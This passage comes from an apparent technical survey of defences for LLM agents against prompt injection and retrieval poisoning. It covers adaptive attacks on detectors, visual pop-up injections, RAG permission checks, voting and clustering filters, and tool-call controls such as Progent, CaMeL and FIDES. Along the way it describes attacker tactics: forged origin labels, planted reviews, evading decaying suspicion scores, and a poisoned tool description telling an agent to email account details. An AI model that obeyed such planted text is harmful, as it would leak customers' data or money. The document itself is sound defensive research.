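Most individual submissions also failed. In the one task that Nasr and colleagues used to test MELON, 0.0% to 2.4% of submissions succeeded, depending on the model, compared with 1.9% to 11.1% without the defence. People succeeded at a rate of 0.4% against Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, and at that rate an attacker would need about 250 submissions on average. A skilled attacker would probably need fewer, because some competitors were beginners or may have sent large numbers of careless attempts. Still, the 100% result for the whole crowd shows only that someone can find a working text, and a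 given attacker may not.

Other defences didn't even lower the success rate per submission. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting, compared with 28.8% without it. Competitors may have reused texts that had already worked on the undefended version of the same task.

### Do the attacker's advantages explain the results?

The search program received the detector's verdict and confidence score after every try, but an attacker who plants a courier's note in an order record gets neither. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) attributes both Zhan's and Nasr's results to attackers who had the model's gradients or could explore the detector's decision boundary.

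That explanation fits Zhan's experiments well, but it doesn't account for the competition. The competitors had no gradients or detector scores, and nobody told them which tasks had a defence. However, they could watch the agent work live, which most outsiders can't do.

Nasr and colleagues reply that security researchers have long assumed an attacker who knows the design and has plenty of computing power, so that a test measures the defence's strength rather than the attacker's limits. They accept that a defence can rely on requiring more computation than any attacker could manage, as encryption does, but one that can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics processors doesn't meet that standard.

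Their argument is convincing on whether an operator can rely on a filter to protect customers' money, but the operator can't use it to estimate how many attacks to expect this month. That estimate depends more on the number of tries than on whether the attacker eventually succeeds. The median number of tries in these tests ranged from 13 to 110.

An attacker can also make many of those tries in private. Anyone can download the Protect AI and Prompt Guard detectors, run them and read their scores. Model Armor is proprietary, so an attacker would have to test it without seeing its internals or hope that a text developed against another detector gets past it.

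### Newer defences, tested by other people

Defences from 2026 have not done much better in independent tests. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested agents that operate websites. The attacker controls an ordinary-looking pop-up, such as a request to sign in again, whose button leads to a fake login page, a permission request or a harmful download. An attack succeeds if the agent types something into the login form, grants the permission or requests the file.

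The attacker had a description of the defence and at most ten tries per page, and received the defence's feedback after each try. The table shows success rates for an agent that reads both the screen and the page's code, and for one that sees only the screen.

| Defence | Code and screen, fixed | Code and screen, adapted | Screen only, fixed | Screen only, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | | 92.0% | |
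| SnapGuard, a screenshot detector | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| WARD-2B, a trained detector | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| DeAction, which compares actions with the task | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| Worked examples of careful reasoning in the prompt | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

Adapted attacks succeeded about 92% of the time, averaged over all the defences. Adaptation explains only a small part of this, because most of the defences barely helped against the fixed pop-ups either. Several defences did stop nearly all of an older set of pop-ups that openly stated the harmful task, so they seem to detect the kind of attack their designers expected.

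SnapGuard is the clearest case of an attacker defeating a defence that had worked. Nearly all of its alarms came from a check on the page's visual complexity, and the test pages had plain borders and simple layouts. The alarms therefore depended more on how the test pages looked than on the attack itself, and the attacker was free to change the background.

The same pages also worked unchanged on two other models, with average success rates between 84% and 95%. An outsider could therefore practise on one agent and attack another, although the same defence protected both in this test.

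Checks in ordinary code have a better record at the narrow job of keeping secrets out of replies. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacking agent that made more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups, revising its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect its own secrets eventually failed, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro revealed all their secrets within ten rounds. The only defence that held was a filter in the application's code that checked each reply before the user saw it. It had no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

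Jawad and Brunel's five-word filter did much worse once the attacker asked for the system prompt in another language. The filters may have performed differently because they were protecting different things. Code can search for a known password, but a rule that recognises every translation or paraphrase of a document is much harder to write.

### Training against more varied attacks

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) retested seven of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues had broken. Averaged across these defences, the strongest fixed attack on each succeeded 21.7% of the time on the small model Qwen3-4B, and the strongest adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time.

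They ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, which they had selected as vulnerable, so some of the rise may come from that selection. The adaptive attacks succeeded much less often than in Nasr's results. That could reflect the model more than the defences, since the search attack succeeded only 57.5% of the time against Qwen3-4B with no defence.

He and colleagues also studied why training fails to carry over to new attacks. As a possible remedy, they had an attacking model generate fresh examples during training, but it found two patterns that worked and mostly repeated them. The defending model learned to resist those two, while its failure rate on an attack family it hadn't seen rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

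The paper's own defence, RETA, makes two changes. A language model describes the strategy behind each generated attack, and the attacking model gets a higher reward for strategies that earlier ones don't explain. Before each tool call, the defending model also has to reason about whether the call follows from the user's request. That request is a better reference point than the suspicious text because an outsider can't rewrite it.

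An early experiment shows what the reasoning step adds to training on attack examples.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attacks not seen in training | Search attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| Attack examples | 49.5% | 19.6% | 40.0% |
| Attack examples and reasoning | 54.6% | 4.2% | 27.5% |

The improvement on fixed attacks is large. The drop from 40.0% to 27.5% is consistent with a change from 16 to 11 successes in 40 cases, which could easily be due to chance.

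He and colleagues report that each of six adaptive attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against the finished RETA system, with averages of 2.92% on one model and 3.75% on another. Those averages match seven and nine successes in 240 attacks. RETA did much better than the older defences, but these results come from its own developers, and the developers of most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also reported rates near zero.

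A low success rate can also mean that the attack malfunctioned. *RAISED* (2026) presents another trained defence and tests it with an attack program called PISmith. The program earned no reward against most combinations of model and defence, so it had no signal to separate better attempts from worse ones. The paper concludes that the failed runs are not evidence of robustness and claims protection only against fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues reduced this lack of feedback in their search attack by having another model grade the failures.

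### Nine real alarms and a hundred false ones

Retraining a detector on the latest attacks can stop them but also cause many false alarms. When Zhang and colleagues retrained WARD-2B on their pop-ups, the attack success rate fell to zero, but the detector also began to flag 76.7% of harmless pop-ups for the agent that reads code and 38.9% for the one that sees only the screen, up from 1.1%. It had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. Zhang and colleagues also don't report giving the attacker another ten tries against the retrained detector.

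Even a false-alarm rate of 1% causes trouble when attacks are rare. Suppose the shop's agent reads 10,000 tool results in a week and ten of them are poisoned. A detector that catches 90% of poisoned results raises nine true alarms. If it wrongly flags 1% of the 9,990 clean results, it also raises about 100 false ones. The chance that any given alarm is real is

$$P(\text{poisoned}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.9\times 10}{0.9\times 10+0.01\times 9{,}990}\approx 8\%$$

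Half of the alarms would be real only if the false-alarm rate fell to about 0.09%. If the attacker adapts and the detector catches only 10% of the poisoned results, as in Zhan's test with the Llama agent, staff would find one real attack for about every 100 false alarms.

Blocking flagged results automatically saves staff time but interrupts the agent's work. If a task involves ten tool results, a 1% false-alarm rate per result disrupts almost 10% of tasks. Nasr's results suggest that some real detectors are much more disruptive, since the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with PIGuard or Protect AI. DeAction raised an alarm in 43 of 60 harmless runs of the agent that reads code.

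Detectors can still stop careless attackers, and Nasr and colleagues recommend them as part of a larger defence. But detectors can't catch forged data, because it contains no instruction to detect.

### Watching the whole conversation

Alarms are more informative when software adds them up. With a 1% false-alarm rate, an ordinary customer who sends 20 messages has only about a 0.1% chance of triggering three or more alarms. An attacker who sends 20 messages, each with a 50% chance of detection, would almost certainly trigger at least three. The 0.1% figure assumes that false alarms are independent, which isn't quite true, because a customer with an unusual problem may set off the detector every time she mentions it.

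Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Cooperative Agents Safeguarding LLMs Against Evolving Multi-Turn Attacks*, built a defence that keeps a running score. In slightly simplified form, the score after message $t$ is

$$S_t=\sigma\left(\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}F(x_k)\right)$$

$F(x_k)$ is how suspicious message $k$ looks, $\lambda$ makes older messages count for less, and $\sigma$ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.8 and three messages in a row each have a suspicion of 1. The total is 0.64 + 0.8 + 1 = 2.44. After five harmless messages with a suspicion of 0, it falls to about 0.80, so an attacker could send harmless messages until the total drops.

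Four language-model agents share the work. One calculates the score and gives vague replies to slow the attacker down, another writes decoy answers that seem helpful but aren't, and a third keeps a log of the attacker's tactics. The fourth, a coordinator, then decides whether to keep monitoring, delay or mislead the attacker, refuse, or escalate.

The main test used 5,200 messages arranged as escalating attacks, from a plain harmful question to a reworded one and then to known jailbreak templates. Li and colleagues prepared the messages in advance, so the attacks didn't adapt to the defence's replies. Li and colleagues also report that the defence almost tripled the number of tokens attackers used, which is hard to interpret when the attack messages already existed.

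Attacks succeeded 1.1% of the time on GPT-5, 2.6% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.0% on DeepSeek-V3. Li and colleagues describe this as an average reduction of 69% relative to five older defences. The success rates were 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points lower than with the best of the five on each model.

They ran only one attack that learns from replies, PAIR, and only on older models. It succeeded 5% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 11% on GPT-4 and 16% on Gemini 2 Flash. PAIR wasn't designed to handle decoys. An attacker who expects decoys could ask the same question in several sessions and compare the answers.

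The defence also wrongly flagged 9% of harmless messages, in a test that appears to have used 100 harmless messages and 100 attacks. At that rate, 9,990 harmless messages would produce about 900 false alarms, each of which can give an honest customer a deliberately misleading answer. All of these tests involved harmful text in a chat, so they don't show whether the method would protect an agent's tools.

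The score also covers only one conversation, so it resets when an attacker opens a new chat. Novikova and colleagues suggest that operators keep a record of refused exchanges, which would solve this if the software could recognise a returning attacker. Accounts are easy to replace, so the shop might do better to count suspicious messages by order number. A fraudster who wants the refund on a particular stranger's order has to name that order in every new chat.

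## Does isolating retrieved text protect an agent?

An operator can limit which texts reach the model, or how much any one text can influence the answer, without first having to recognise hostile text, as filters and trained models must. "Retrieval isolation" is a loose name for several such measures, which address different attacks.

| Measure | How it works | Attack it addresses |
|---|---|---|
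| Separate stores | Each customer's documents have their own vector store | Reading another customer's documents or memories |
| Permission checks before search | The search covers only documents that this user may read | The same, in a shared store |
| Write limits | Only approved people or programs can add documents | Poisoning |
| Origin labels | Each passage carries a record of who wrote it | Poisoning and forged facts |
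| Separate reading | The model answers from each passage alone, and software combines the answers | A few planted passages that outweigh honest ones |

### Permission checks before the search

A vector store ranks chunks by similarity, which doesn't depend on who is asking. If all the shop's customers share one vector store, a question about a stranger's kettle can retrieve that stranger's support ticket. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), early releases of several vector databases had no login.

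Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, add the missing condition. For a user $u$ and a query $q$, the search may return documents only from the set

$$\{d\in D:\ \mathrm{relevance}(q,d)>\theta\ \text{ and }\ P(u,d)=\text{permit}\}$$

Here $D$ is the whole collection, $\theta$ is a minimum relevance, and $P$ is the access policy. The policy identifies the user from their login, so a customer can't change the result by claiming to be a manager in the chat.

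Retrieving only the documents that a user's account may read limits what any prompt can extract. The model writes its reply from the conversation, its instructions, its training and the retrieved chunks. If another user's ticket is in none of these, no wording can bring out its contents. An attacker with unlimited tries gets at most what their own account may read.

An instruction not to reveal the ticket gives no such limit, because the ticket is in the model's input and an attacker who keeps trying needs the model to disobey only once.

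Arceo and Narsing, who work at the software company Red Hat, tested the permission checks in their own open-source system, using 300 synthetic documents from three departments and an agent running on GPT-4o-mini. Without the checks, 98% to 100% of questions about another department's documents retrieved at least one forbidden chunk. They also sent 90 prompt injections, some of which impersonated someone else, and 62% to 80% of these retrieved forbidden chunks without the checks. When the checks were on, none of the questions or injections retrieved a forbidden chunk.

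The injections leaked less often than the plain questions, so ordinary search caused the leaks rather than clever wording. Zero leaks in 90 tries is by itself compatible with a true leak rate of about 4%. The design is stronger evidence because it keeps forbidden text away from the model.

### Filtering too late, and other gaps

The software should check permissions during the search, not afterwards. If it takes the most similar chunks from everyone's documents and then removes the forbidden ones, other people's documents can crowd out the user's own. When Arceo and Narsing tested filtering after the search, the search found 100% of the relevant chunks in a store of 100 chunks, 10% in a store of 1,000 and 0.2% in a store of 50,000. A user who gets an unusually short list of results could also guess that forbidden documents match the query.

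Separate stores avoid this problem but use more storage. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, note that with full separation, the database stores an embedding once for every role that may read it. The shop would need a copy of its returns policy for each customer, unless it kept public documents in a common store. Han and colleagues recommend separate partitions for queries that cover a small part of the data and a shared, filtered index for broad ones.

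Another option is to keep embeddings and permissions in one ordinary database. In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) did this with PostgreSQL and 50,000 documents. They report no leaks between customers, and searches within one customer's documents took 74% less time than in a conventional set-up with several databases.

The permission check limits extraction only if the permissions are correct. If an employee files a ticket under the wrong customer, that customer can read it however well the check works. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of RAG protection, finds that claims of zero leakage almost always depend on fragile assumptions, such as error-free permission data. Noise and encryption, which *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists as separate controls, don't correct wrong permissions.

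Requests can also bypass the search's access check. A tool may fetch records with the agent's own login, which can have wider access than the customer's. An app on the customer's device may call a search function that has no check. Arceo and Narsing therefore run the search, the tools and the checks on the company's server, where the customer can't alter them.

### A poisoned review that everyone may read

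Permission checks don't stop a planted product review. Reviews are public, so $P(u,d)$ is "permit" for every customer, as it is for the returns policy.

The checks still limit the damage. If the agent reads the review while helping one customer, it can't leak another customer's ticket, because it never retrieved that ticket. But the review may cause it to send the first customer's refund to the wrong account. Separate memories also give only partial protection. They block MINJA, in which the attacker and victim share a memory, but not an attack through a poisoned tool result that the customer's own agent saves.

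Write limits address poisoning more directly. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) describes a test in which the software withheld chunks from any document whose digital fingerprint was not on an approved list. No planted chunk reached the model. Some attacks still succeeded because LightRAG also extracts short descriptions of the things and relationships in each document, and the software retrieved those descriptions without checking where they came from.

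Genuine documents also got through this gap. When the researchers added a real amendment that wasn't on the list, its wording reached the model through the descriptions in 14 of 16 cases. Closing the gap would stop the attacks, but it would also hide every new amendment until someone approved it. In the shop, this could delay a safety recall for the kettle.

Approval also fails if the attacker has a trusted account. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) cites an earlier test in which an origin check worked no better than no defence against an insider with valid signing credentials. It therefore proposes giving new documents only provisional visibility until they meet requirements beyond a valid origin.

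The shop can't stop people outside its staff from writing reviews, but it can store reviews separately and exclude them from searches about refunds. A planted review could still mislead a customer who asks whether a kettle is any good, but it would no longer appear beside the returns policy.

### What an origin label can prove

To keep reviews out of those searches, the software needs a record of which passages came from reviews. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends keeping a record of origin with a text as software splits, embeds, retrieves and summarises it. Current vector databases often store little of this information. LightRAG's descriptions show what goes wrong when the record is lost.

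Showing the model a label and letting it decide how far to trust the text is a weaker defense than having software use the label to block the passage. *The Envelope Layer* (2026) explains that a label in the model's input is a claim within the text, not proof of where the text came from. In its tests, attacks with realistic forged labels succeeded more often, even though the system prompt declared incoming content untrusted. Choi and colleagues exploited the same weakness by forging senders and authors.

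A digital signature that software verifies would prevent this kind of forgery, though a real author can still sign a false statement. Visible labels may help against attackers who don't forge them. The LightRAG paper cites another team's finding that a simple note about credibility was the most effective defence that team tested.

### Letting the passages vote

If a planted passage does reach the model, the software can still limit its influence. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced a method called RobustRAG that isolates passages and then aggregates the answers:

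1. The search returns $k$ passages, ten in the main tests.
2. The model answers the question from each passage alone, or replies that it doesn't know.
3. The software combines the answers.

A planted passage can therefore change only one of the ten answers. For multiple-choice questions, the software takes a majority vote. Suppose six passages support the true answer, two support the same wrong answer and two give no answer. If an attacker replaces one of the six with a passage supporting the wrong answer, the vote becomes 5–3 and the true answer still wins. Replacing two makes it a 4–4 tie, so the true answer is no longer certain to win.

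Each replacement can take a vote from the leader and give it to the rival, so the lead shrinks by two. If $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the leader and the runner-up, the leader survives any $r$ replacements when

$$n_1-n_2>2r$$

Attackers add passages more often than they replace ones of their choice. Each added passage pushes the lowest-ranked one out of the results. Xiang and colleagues' main guarantee therefore counts only the passages that remain after $k'$ additions, and requires a lead of more than $k'$ votes among them. If the two passages that drop out gave no answer, the correct answer wins 6–4. If both supported the correct answer, the vote is again tied 4–4.

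The guarantee covers any wording, which a list of failed attacks could not establish. It holds even against an attacker who knows the whole system, because each passage gets only one vote, however persuasive it is.

Free-text answers have to be combined another way, since a simple vote would treat "a month" and "30 days" as different. In one version, the software counts keywords across the answers, drops the rare ones and asks the model to write a final answer from the rest. In another, it adds up the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token.

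These results are for Llama 2 7B, using the keyword version for everything except multiple choice. The last column shows the worst case when one of the ten passages is planted.

| Task | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 79% correct | 78% | 69% |
| Short answers, RealtimeQA | 61% correct | 64% | 34% |
| Short answers, Natural Questions | 57% correct | 56% | 31% |
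| Biographies, score out of 100 | 72 | 62 | 46 |

The model is old, so the percentages are out of date, but the reasoning behind the vote still applies. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG, rather than ten times as long, because each of the ten inputs is short.

### Why the vote suits short facts

The guarantee requires that few passages are planted and that they are outnumbered by legitimate passages that can each answer the question alone. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues argue in *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) that real searches rarely meet these conditions.

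A question about the length of the kettle's guarantee may well meet these conditions, because several pages could state it. Whether the customer should get a refund depends on the policy, the order and her message together, so the model may answer "I don't know" from each genuine passage. A single planted passage that states a confident answer could then determine the final answer. Longer texts also lose detail when software reduces them to common keywords, which may explain why the biographies got worse even without an attack.

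The vote also protects only the combined answer. If the model could call tools while reading a single passage, a planted instruction could cause harm before the vote. Some designs avoid this by using a quarantined model, which has no tools, to read untrusted text on behalf of a separate planner.

### One planted document, then several

*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tested RobustRAG and four other defences on newer models. The attacker planted one document of at most 100 words and didn't know which defence was in use. The document named the correct answer and gave a reason to reject it, for example that older sources had miscounted. The table shows attack success, averaged over three sets of 100 questions.

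| Defence | What it does | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 69% | 74% |
| Paraphrase | Rewrites the question before the search | 60% | 61% |
| TrustRAG | Removes suspicious groups of passages and those that conflict with the model's knowledge | 41% | 41% |
| InstructRAG | Tells the model to examine the passages critically | 22% | 20% |
| RobustRAG | Reads the passages separately | 20% | 14% |
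| AstuteRAG | Has the model compare the passages with what it already knows | 8% | 64% |

RobustRAG's average on GPT-5.2 includes a much higher rate on HotpotQA (37%) than on the other two datasets (15% and 8%). This fits the weakness described above, because HotpotQA questions require facts from several documents. AstuteRAG's results depended heavily on the model. AstuteRAG would probably help less in the shop, because a model can't check a private refund rule against its training.

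An attacker can defeat the vote by planting more documents. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested RobustRAG with PoisonedRAG's texts and ten retrieved passages. On Llama 2 13B, attacks succeeded 20% to 33% of the time with three planted texts and 62% to 76% with five. The theory predicts this, since no guarantee is possible once half of the passages are false.

In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) planted ten documents per question, enough to break RobustRAG's assumption that most retrieved documents are genuine. An attacker who can post one review can usually post ten, so RobustRAG's vote is only as reliable as the limits on how much one person can post. If a shop accepts one review per purchase, for example, the attacker has to buy another item for each extra vote.

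### Removing suspicious groups

Several planted texts that support the same false answer tend to have similar embeddings. Jiao and colleagues' own defence, GuardRAG, looks for such groups. It retrieves ten passages instead of five, removes near-copies and sorts the rest into clusters. It then gives each cluster of three or more a score

$$S=r\cdot\log(n+1)\cdot\frac{1}{\sigma+\epsilon}$$

where $r$ is the cluster's similarity to the question, $n$ is the number of passages in it, $\sigma$ is their average distance from its centre, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The software deletes the cluster with the highest score.

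Jiao and colleagues tested two attackers who tried to avoid forming a cluster. The first split five texts into groups of three and two, and GuardRAG reduced this attacker's success rate from 76% to 6%. The second wrote 15 texts and used feedback from the defence to choose the best five. GuardRAG still reduced the success rate from 77% to 23%, but only 64% of answers were correct. GuardRAG isn't designed to stop a single planted text, because one text can't form a cluster of three.

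GuardRAG can also delete honest passages. When the collection contained several that said the same thing in different words, accuracy without any attack fell from 90% to 72%. This conflicts with voting, which needs honest passages to agree. Three pages that explain the kettle's guarantee would strengthen RobustRAG's answer, but GuardRAG might treat them as an attack.

TrustRAG can lose far more accuracy. Jung and colleagues tested it with no attack on NeoQA, whose questions concern invented events that a model can't know from training. TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29% to 6%. A shop whose answers exist only in its own documents could hardly use it, even though it was the strongest of the seven defences against CamoDocs. Jung and colleagues designed their attack texts to avoid clusters but didn't tune them to each defence.

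### Splitting documents before the search

RAGPart, one of the two defences that Pathmanathan and colleagues propose, splits each document into fragments, embeds them separately, averages the embeddings in different combinations and runs a search with each combination. It then passes the documents that appear most often in the results to the model.

Suppose an attacker plants a document with three fragments and puts the question at the start, so the fragments' similarities to the question are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. Averaging them in pairs gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. A legitimate document whose fragments all score 0.6 ranks higher whichever pair is used.

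Pathmanathan and colleagues tested the method on two collections with four kinds of planted text, and report fewer successful attacks with little loss in search quality. They measured only whether the search returned a planted document, not what a model then answered. None of the attacks targeted the averaging itself, although one spread its added tokens through the whole document. They argue that a text built to beat the averaging would need an abnormal embedding, but did not test this.

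### How adaptive were the tests?

Many filters get good results partly because tests often put the question in front of each planted text, a method copied from PoisonedRAG. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, examined 21 published evaluations of defences. At least eight used planted texts that contained the question, and another five used texts with telltale lengths or repetition. Twelve didn't report how often the defence removed legitimate passages at the setting it would use in practice.

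Kumar and Sahaym then rebuilt one filter, RAGuard, and deleted the question from PoisonedRAG's texts. The search still returned 93% of the texts, but the share that RAGuard missed rose from 19% to 76%. They report that the filter's original evaluation, in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), included two adaptive attacks but no test with the question removed.

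*Protection Is Not One Event* says that research on poisoning has a strong tradition of adaptive testing, but the attackers described as adaptive vary widely. In *TriShieldRAG* (2026), the attacker only left the question out of the attack, and the three-layer defence did considerably worse. In *RAGSentinel* (2026), the attacker knew the whole design but couldn't query the model that the filter uses to compare passages. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) reports attack success as low as 5% against attackers who knew about its clustering filter and changed their wording to avoid it, compared with 76% for RobustRAG in the same test.

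Few studies in this area test attackers who revise their texts using the filter's responses, as Jiao and colleagues did in their second test. Kumar and Sahaym also tested a filter they had trained themselves against an attacker who knew the defence, and 97.7% of the planted documents got past the filter.

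## Do restricted tools hold when the model is deceived?

If hostile text gets past the filters and reaches the model, an operator can still limit what the model's tool calls can do. Designers of such limits assume that an attacker will eventually fool the model. They therefore have ordinary software decide whether to allow each tool call, so that it can block a harmful call from a deceived model.

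The guiding principle is *least privilege*: each component gets only the permissions its current task needs. This starts with the account that the agent's tools use. If the shop's refund tool uses an account that can pay money only to the card that paid for the order, no wording in a product review can send the money to a stranger. If it uses the finance department's account, preventing this depends on the model. The refund service can also run its own checks, like the payments lookup that Amit recommends for the flight server, to confirm that the order belongs to this customer and that the shop hasn't already refunded it.

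These limits have to allow every task the agent might do, so an agent that sometimes emails receipts has an email tool even while it is only reading reviews. The limits can be tighter only if they change with the task.

### Permissions for one task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes software that sits between an agent and its tools and checks each tool call against a list of rules. A rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, such as allowing messages to only one recipient. The software blocks any call that no rule allows, and rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it. When a call is blocked, the agent gets an error message with the reason and can try something else.

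A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before the agent reads anything else. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email:

1. The first rules allow only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages in the user's Slack, a workplace chat. The rule-writing model proposes to allow the tools for reading mail and posting to Slack.
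3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model narrows the posting rule to that name.
4. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the software blocks the call.

The hostile message in step 4 might also persuade the rule-writing model to add a permission for email. Progent therefore compares the old and new rules with an SMT solver, a program that can prove whether one set of logical conditions implies another. If $A(P)$ is the set of tool calls that the current rules $P$ allow, new rules $P'$ take effect automatically only when

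$$A(P')\subseteq A(P)$$

Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. The solver can't distinguish the useful expansion in step 2 from a malicious one in step 4, so the approver has to.

With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, Progent reduced the attack success rate in AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as without Progent. With Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, the attack success rate in AgentDojo fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

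In these tests, the software automatically approved every expansion to imitate a careless user. This is a harsh test, but it also removes the solver's guarantee. The low rates therefore show that the model usually wrote sensible rules, but they are weak evidence of how many attacks the solver would stop. The first rules, without updates, had already cut attack success in AgentDojo to 2.5%.

When a person reviewed all the rules, no attack succeeded. Shi, He and colleagues assumed that this person would never allow payments to arbitrary recipients or add a malicious address, so this result follows largely from their assumption.

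### A plan written before the agent reads

CaMeL, a design from 2025, prevents untrusted text from changing the agent's plan. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its three parts. A planning model writes a plan from the user's request. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter, the program that runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a policy before each tool call.

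Suppose a user asks an agent to send the budget file to the address in yesterday's meeting notes. The planning model might write these steps:

1. Open yesterday's meeting notes.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the email address.
3. Open the budget file.
4. Send the file to that address.

Now suppose that an attacker has altered the notes. The result depends on what the attacker changed.

| Change to the notes | What happens in CaMeL | Result |
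|---|---|---|
| An added instruction to forward the inbox | The quarantined model may obey, but it has no tools, and the plan has no such step | The attack fails |
| The attacker's address in place of the right one | The plan runs as written, and the interpreter knows that the address came from the notes | Depends on the policy for recipients |
| The address of the wrong colleague, who may also read the file | The same | A policy based on reading rights lets it through |
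| False figures, in a task that also asks for a summary | The quarantined model summarises the false figures | The attack works |

In the second row, the attacker doesn't need either model to obey an instruction, because the user asked the agent to use the address in the notes. If the policy allows any recipient, the file leaks. If it allows only addresses that the user typed or that appear in the company directory, the file stays safe, but the agent can't send it to a genuine outside partner whose address is only in the notes. A third policy, allowing only people who already have permission to read the file, would protect its contents no matter who wrote the notes, but the user must change the file's permissions before sharing it with anyone new.

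CaMeL blocks the altered recipient attack only if somebody has written a suitable policy for recipients, although *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* presents it as an attack that CaMeL blocks by design.

The policy gives more control than a *sandbox*, which restricts the programs and connections that an agent can use. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits outgoing email, it also permits a plausible email containing stolen data. CaMeL can allow one email and block another because it tracks where the contents came from. The same paper recommends replacing the restricted form of Python used for plans with a simpler language that has bounded loops and explicit conditions, because some of Python's features make it hard to analyse a plan before running it.

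CaMeL also can't plan ahead for a task like the to-do list in Progent's example, because the steps depend on an email that the planning model isn't allowed to read.

### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL's interpreter is one form of *information-flow control*, in which software labels data by origin and sensitivity and blocks actions that would send the data where the labels don't allow. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) develops the rules for such labels and applies them in a system called FIDES.

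In its detailed form, a label lists who may read a piece of data, $S$, and who could have written it, $W$. When the agent combines two pieces, the label of the result is

$$(S_1,W_1)\sqcup(S_2,W_2)=(S_1\cap S_2,\;W_1\cup W_2)$$

For example, if staff and the customer may read an order record, and staff and the supplier may read an invoice, then only staff may read a text that draws on both. If a courier could have written part of the record, the courier also counts as a possible author of that text.

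FIDES can then enforce two policies before a tool call. The first allows an action with serious consequences only if everything that influenced it is trusted. The second allows the agent to send data with readers $S$ through a channel with readers $R$ only if

$$R\subseteq S$$

so that everyone who receives the data may read it. The second policy doesn't stop an attacker from hijacking the agent, but it limits what the attacker can get out.

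Applied simply, the first policy would soon leave the agent unable to act, because one courier's note in the model's input makes everything the model writes afterwards untrusted. FIDES therefore stores the note under a name, which the planning model uses without seeing the text. FIDES hides text this way only when reading it would make the conversation's label more restrictive. CaMeL has a similar separation, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces both to the Dual LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023.

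A policy can also set different rules for a message's recipient and its body. For an email, it can require a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted body, such as a summary of web pages.

When the planning model needs information from a text that is hidden from it, it queries a quarantined model and specifies the form of the answer. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit of information, too little to contain an injected instruction, so Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy may let it influence an important action. An attacker can still exploit that answer by making it false. If a refund depends on whether a customer's letter proves that a kettle was faulty, a convincing false letter is enough to obtain the refund.

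Information can also leak through the agent's choices. If the agent contacts a cancer clinic only when a patient's record contains a certain diagnosis, anyone who sees the call learns the diagnosis, even if the message contains nothing from the record. FIDES doesn't prevent this. Preventing it would mean blocking almost every publicly visible action after the agent has read anything private.

With its policies on, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With GPT-4o, it completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner, and with OpenAI's o1, 16% more. With the policies off, its extra steps reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3%. Attacks also got through, so hiding text from the planning model is not enough without a policy on the tool calls.

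### Poisoned tool descriptions

Progent and FIDES trust the descriptions of the agent's tools. That is reasonable when the operator writes them, but an agent that connects to outside services through MCP reads descriptions that other companies wrote.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice Before You Act*, tested what an attacker could do with these descriptions. In the shop, the description of an outside parcel tracker might claim that the agent must email the customer's account details to a given address before issuing any refund. The descriptions stay in the model's input at every step, so the agent may do this without ever using the tracker.

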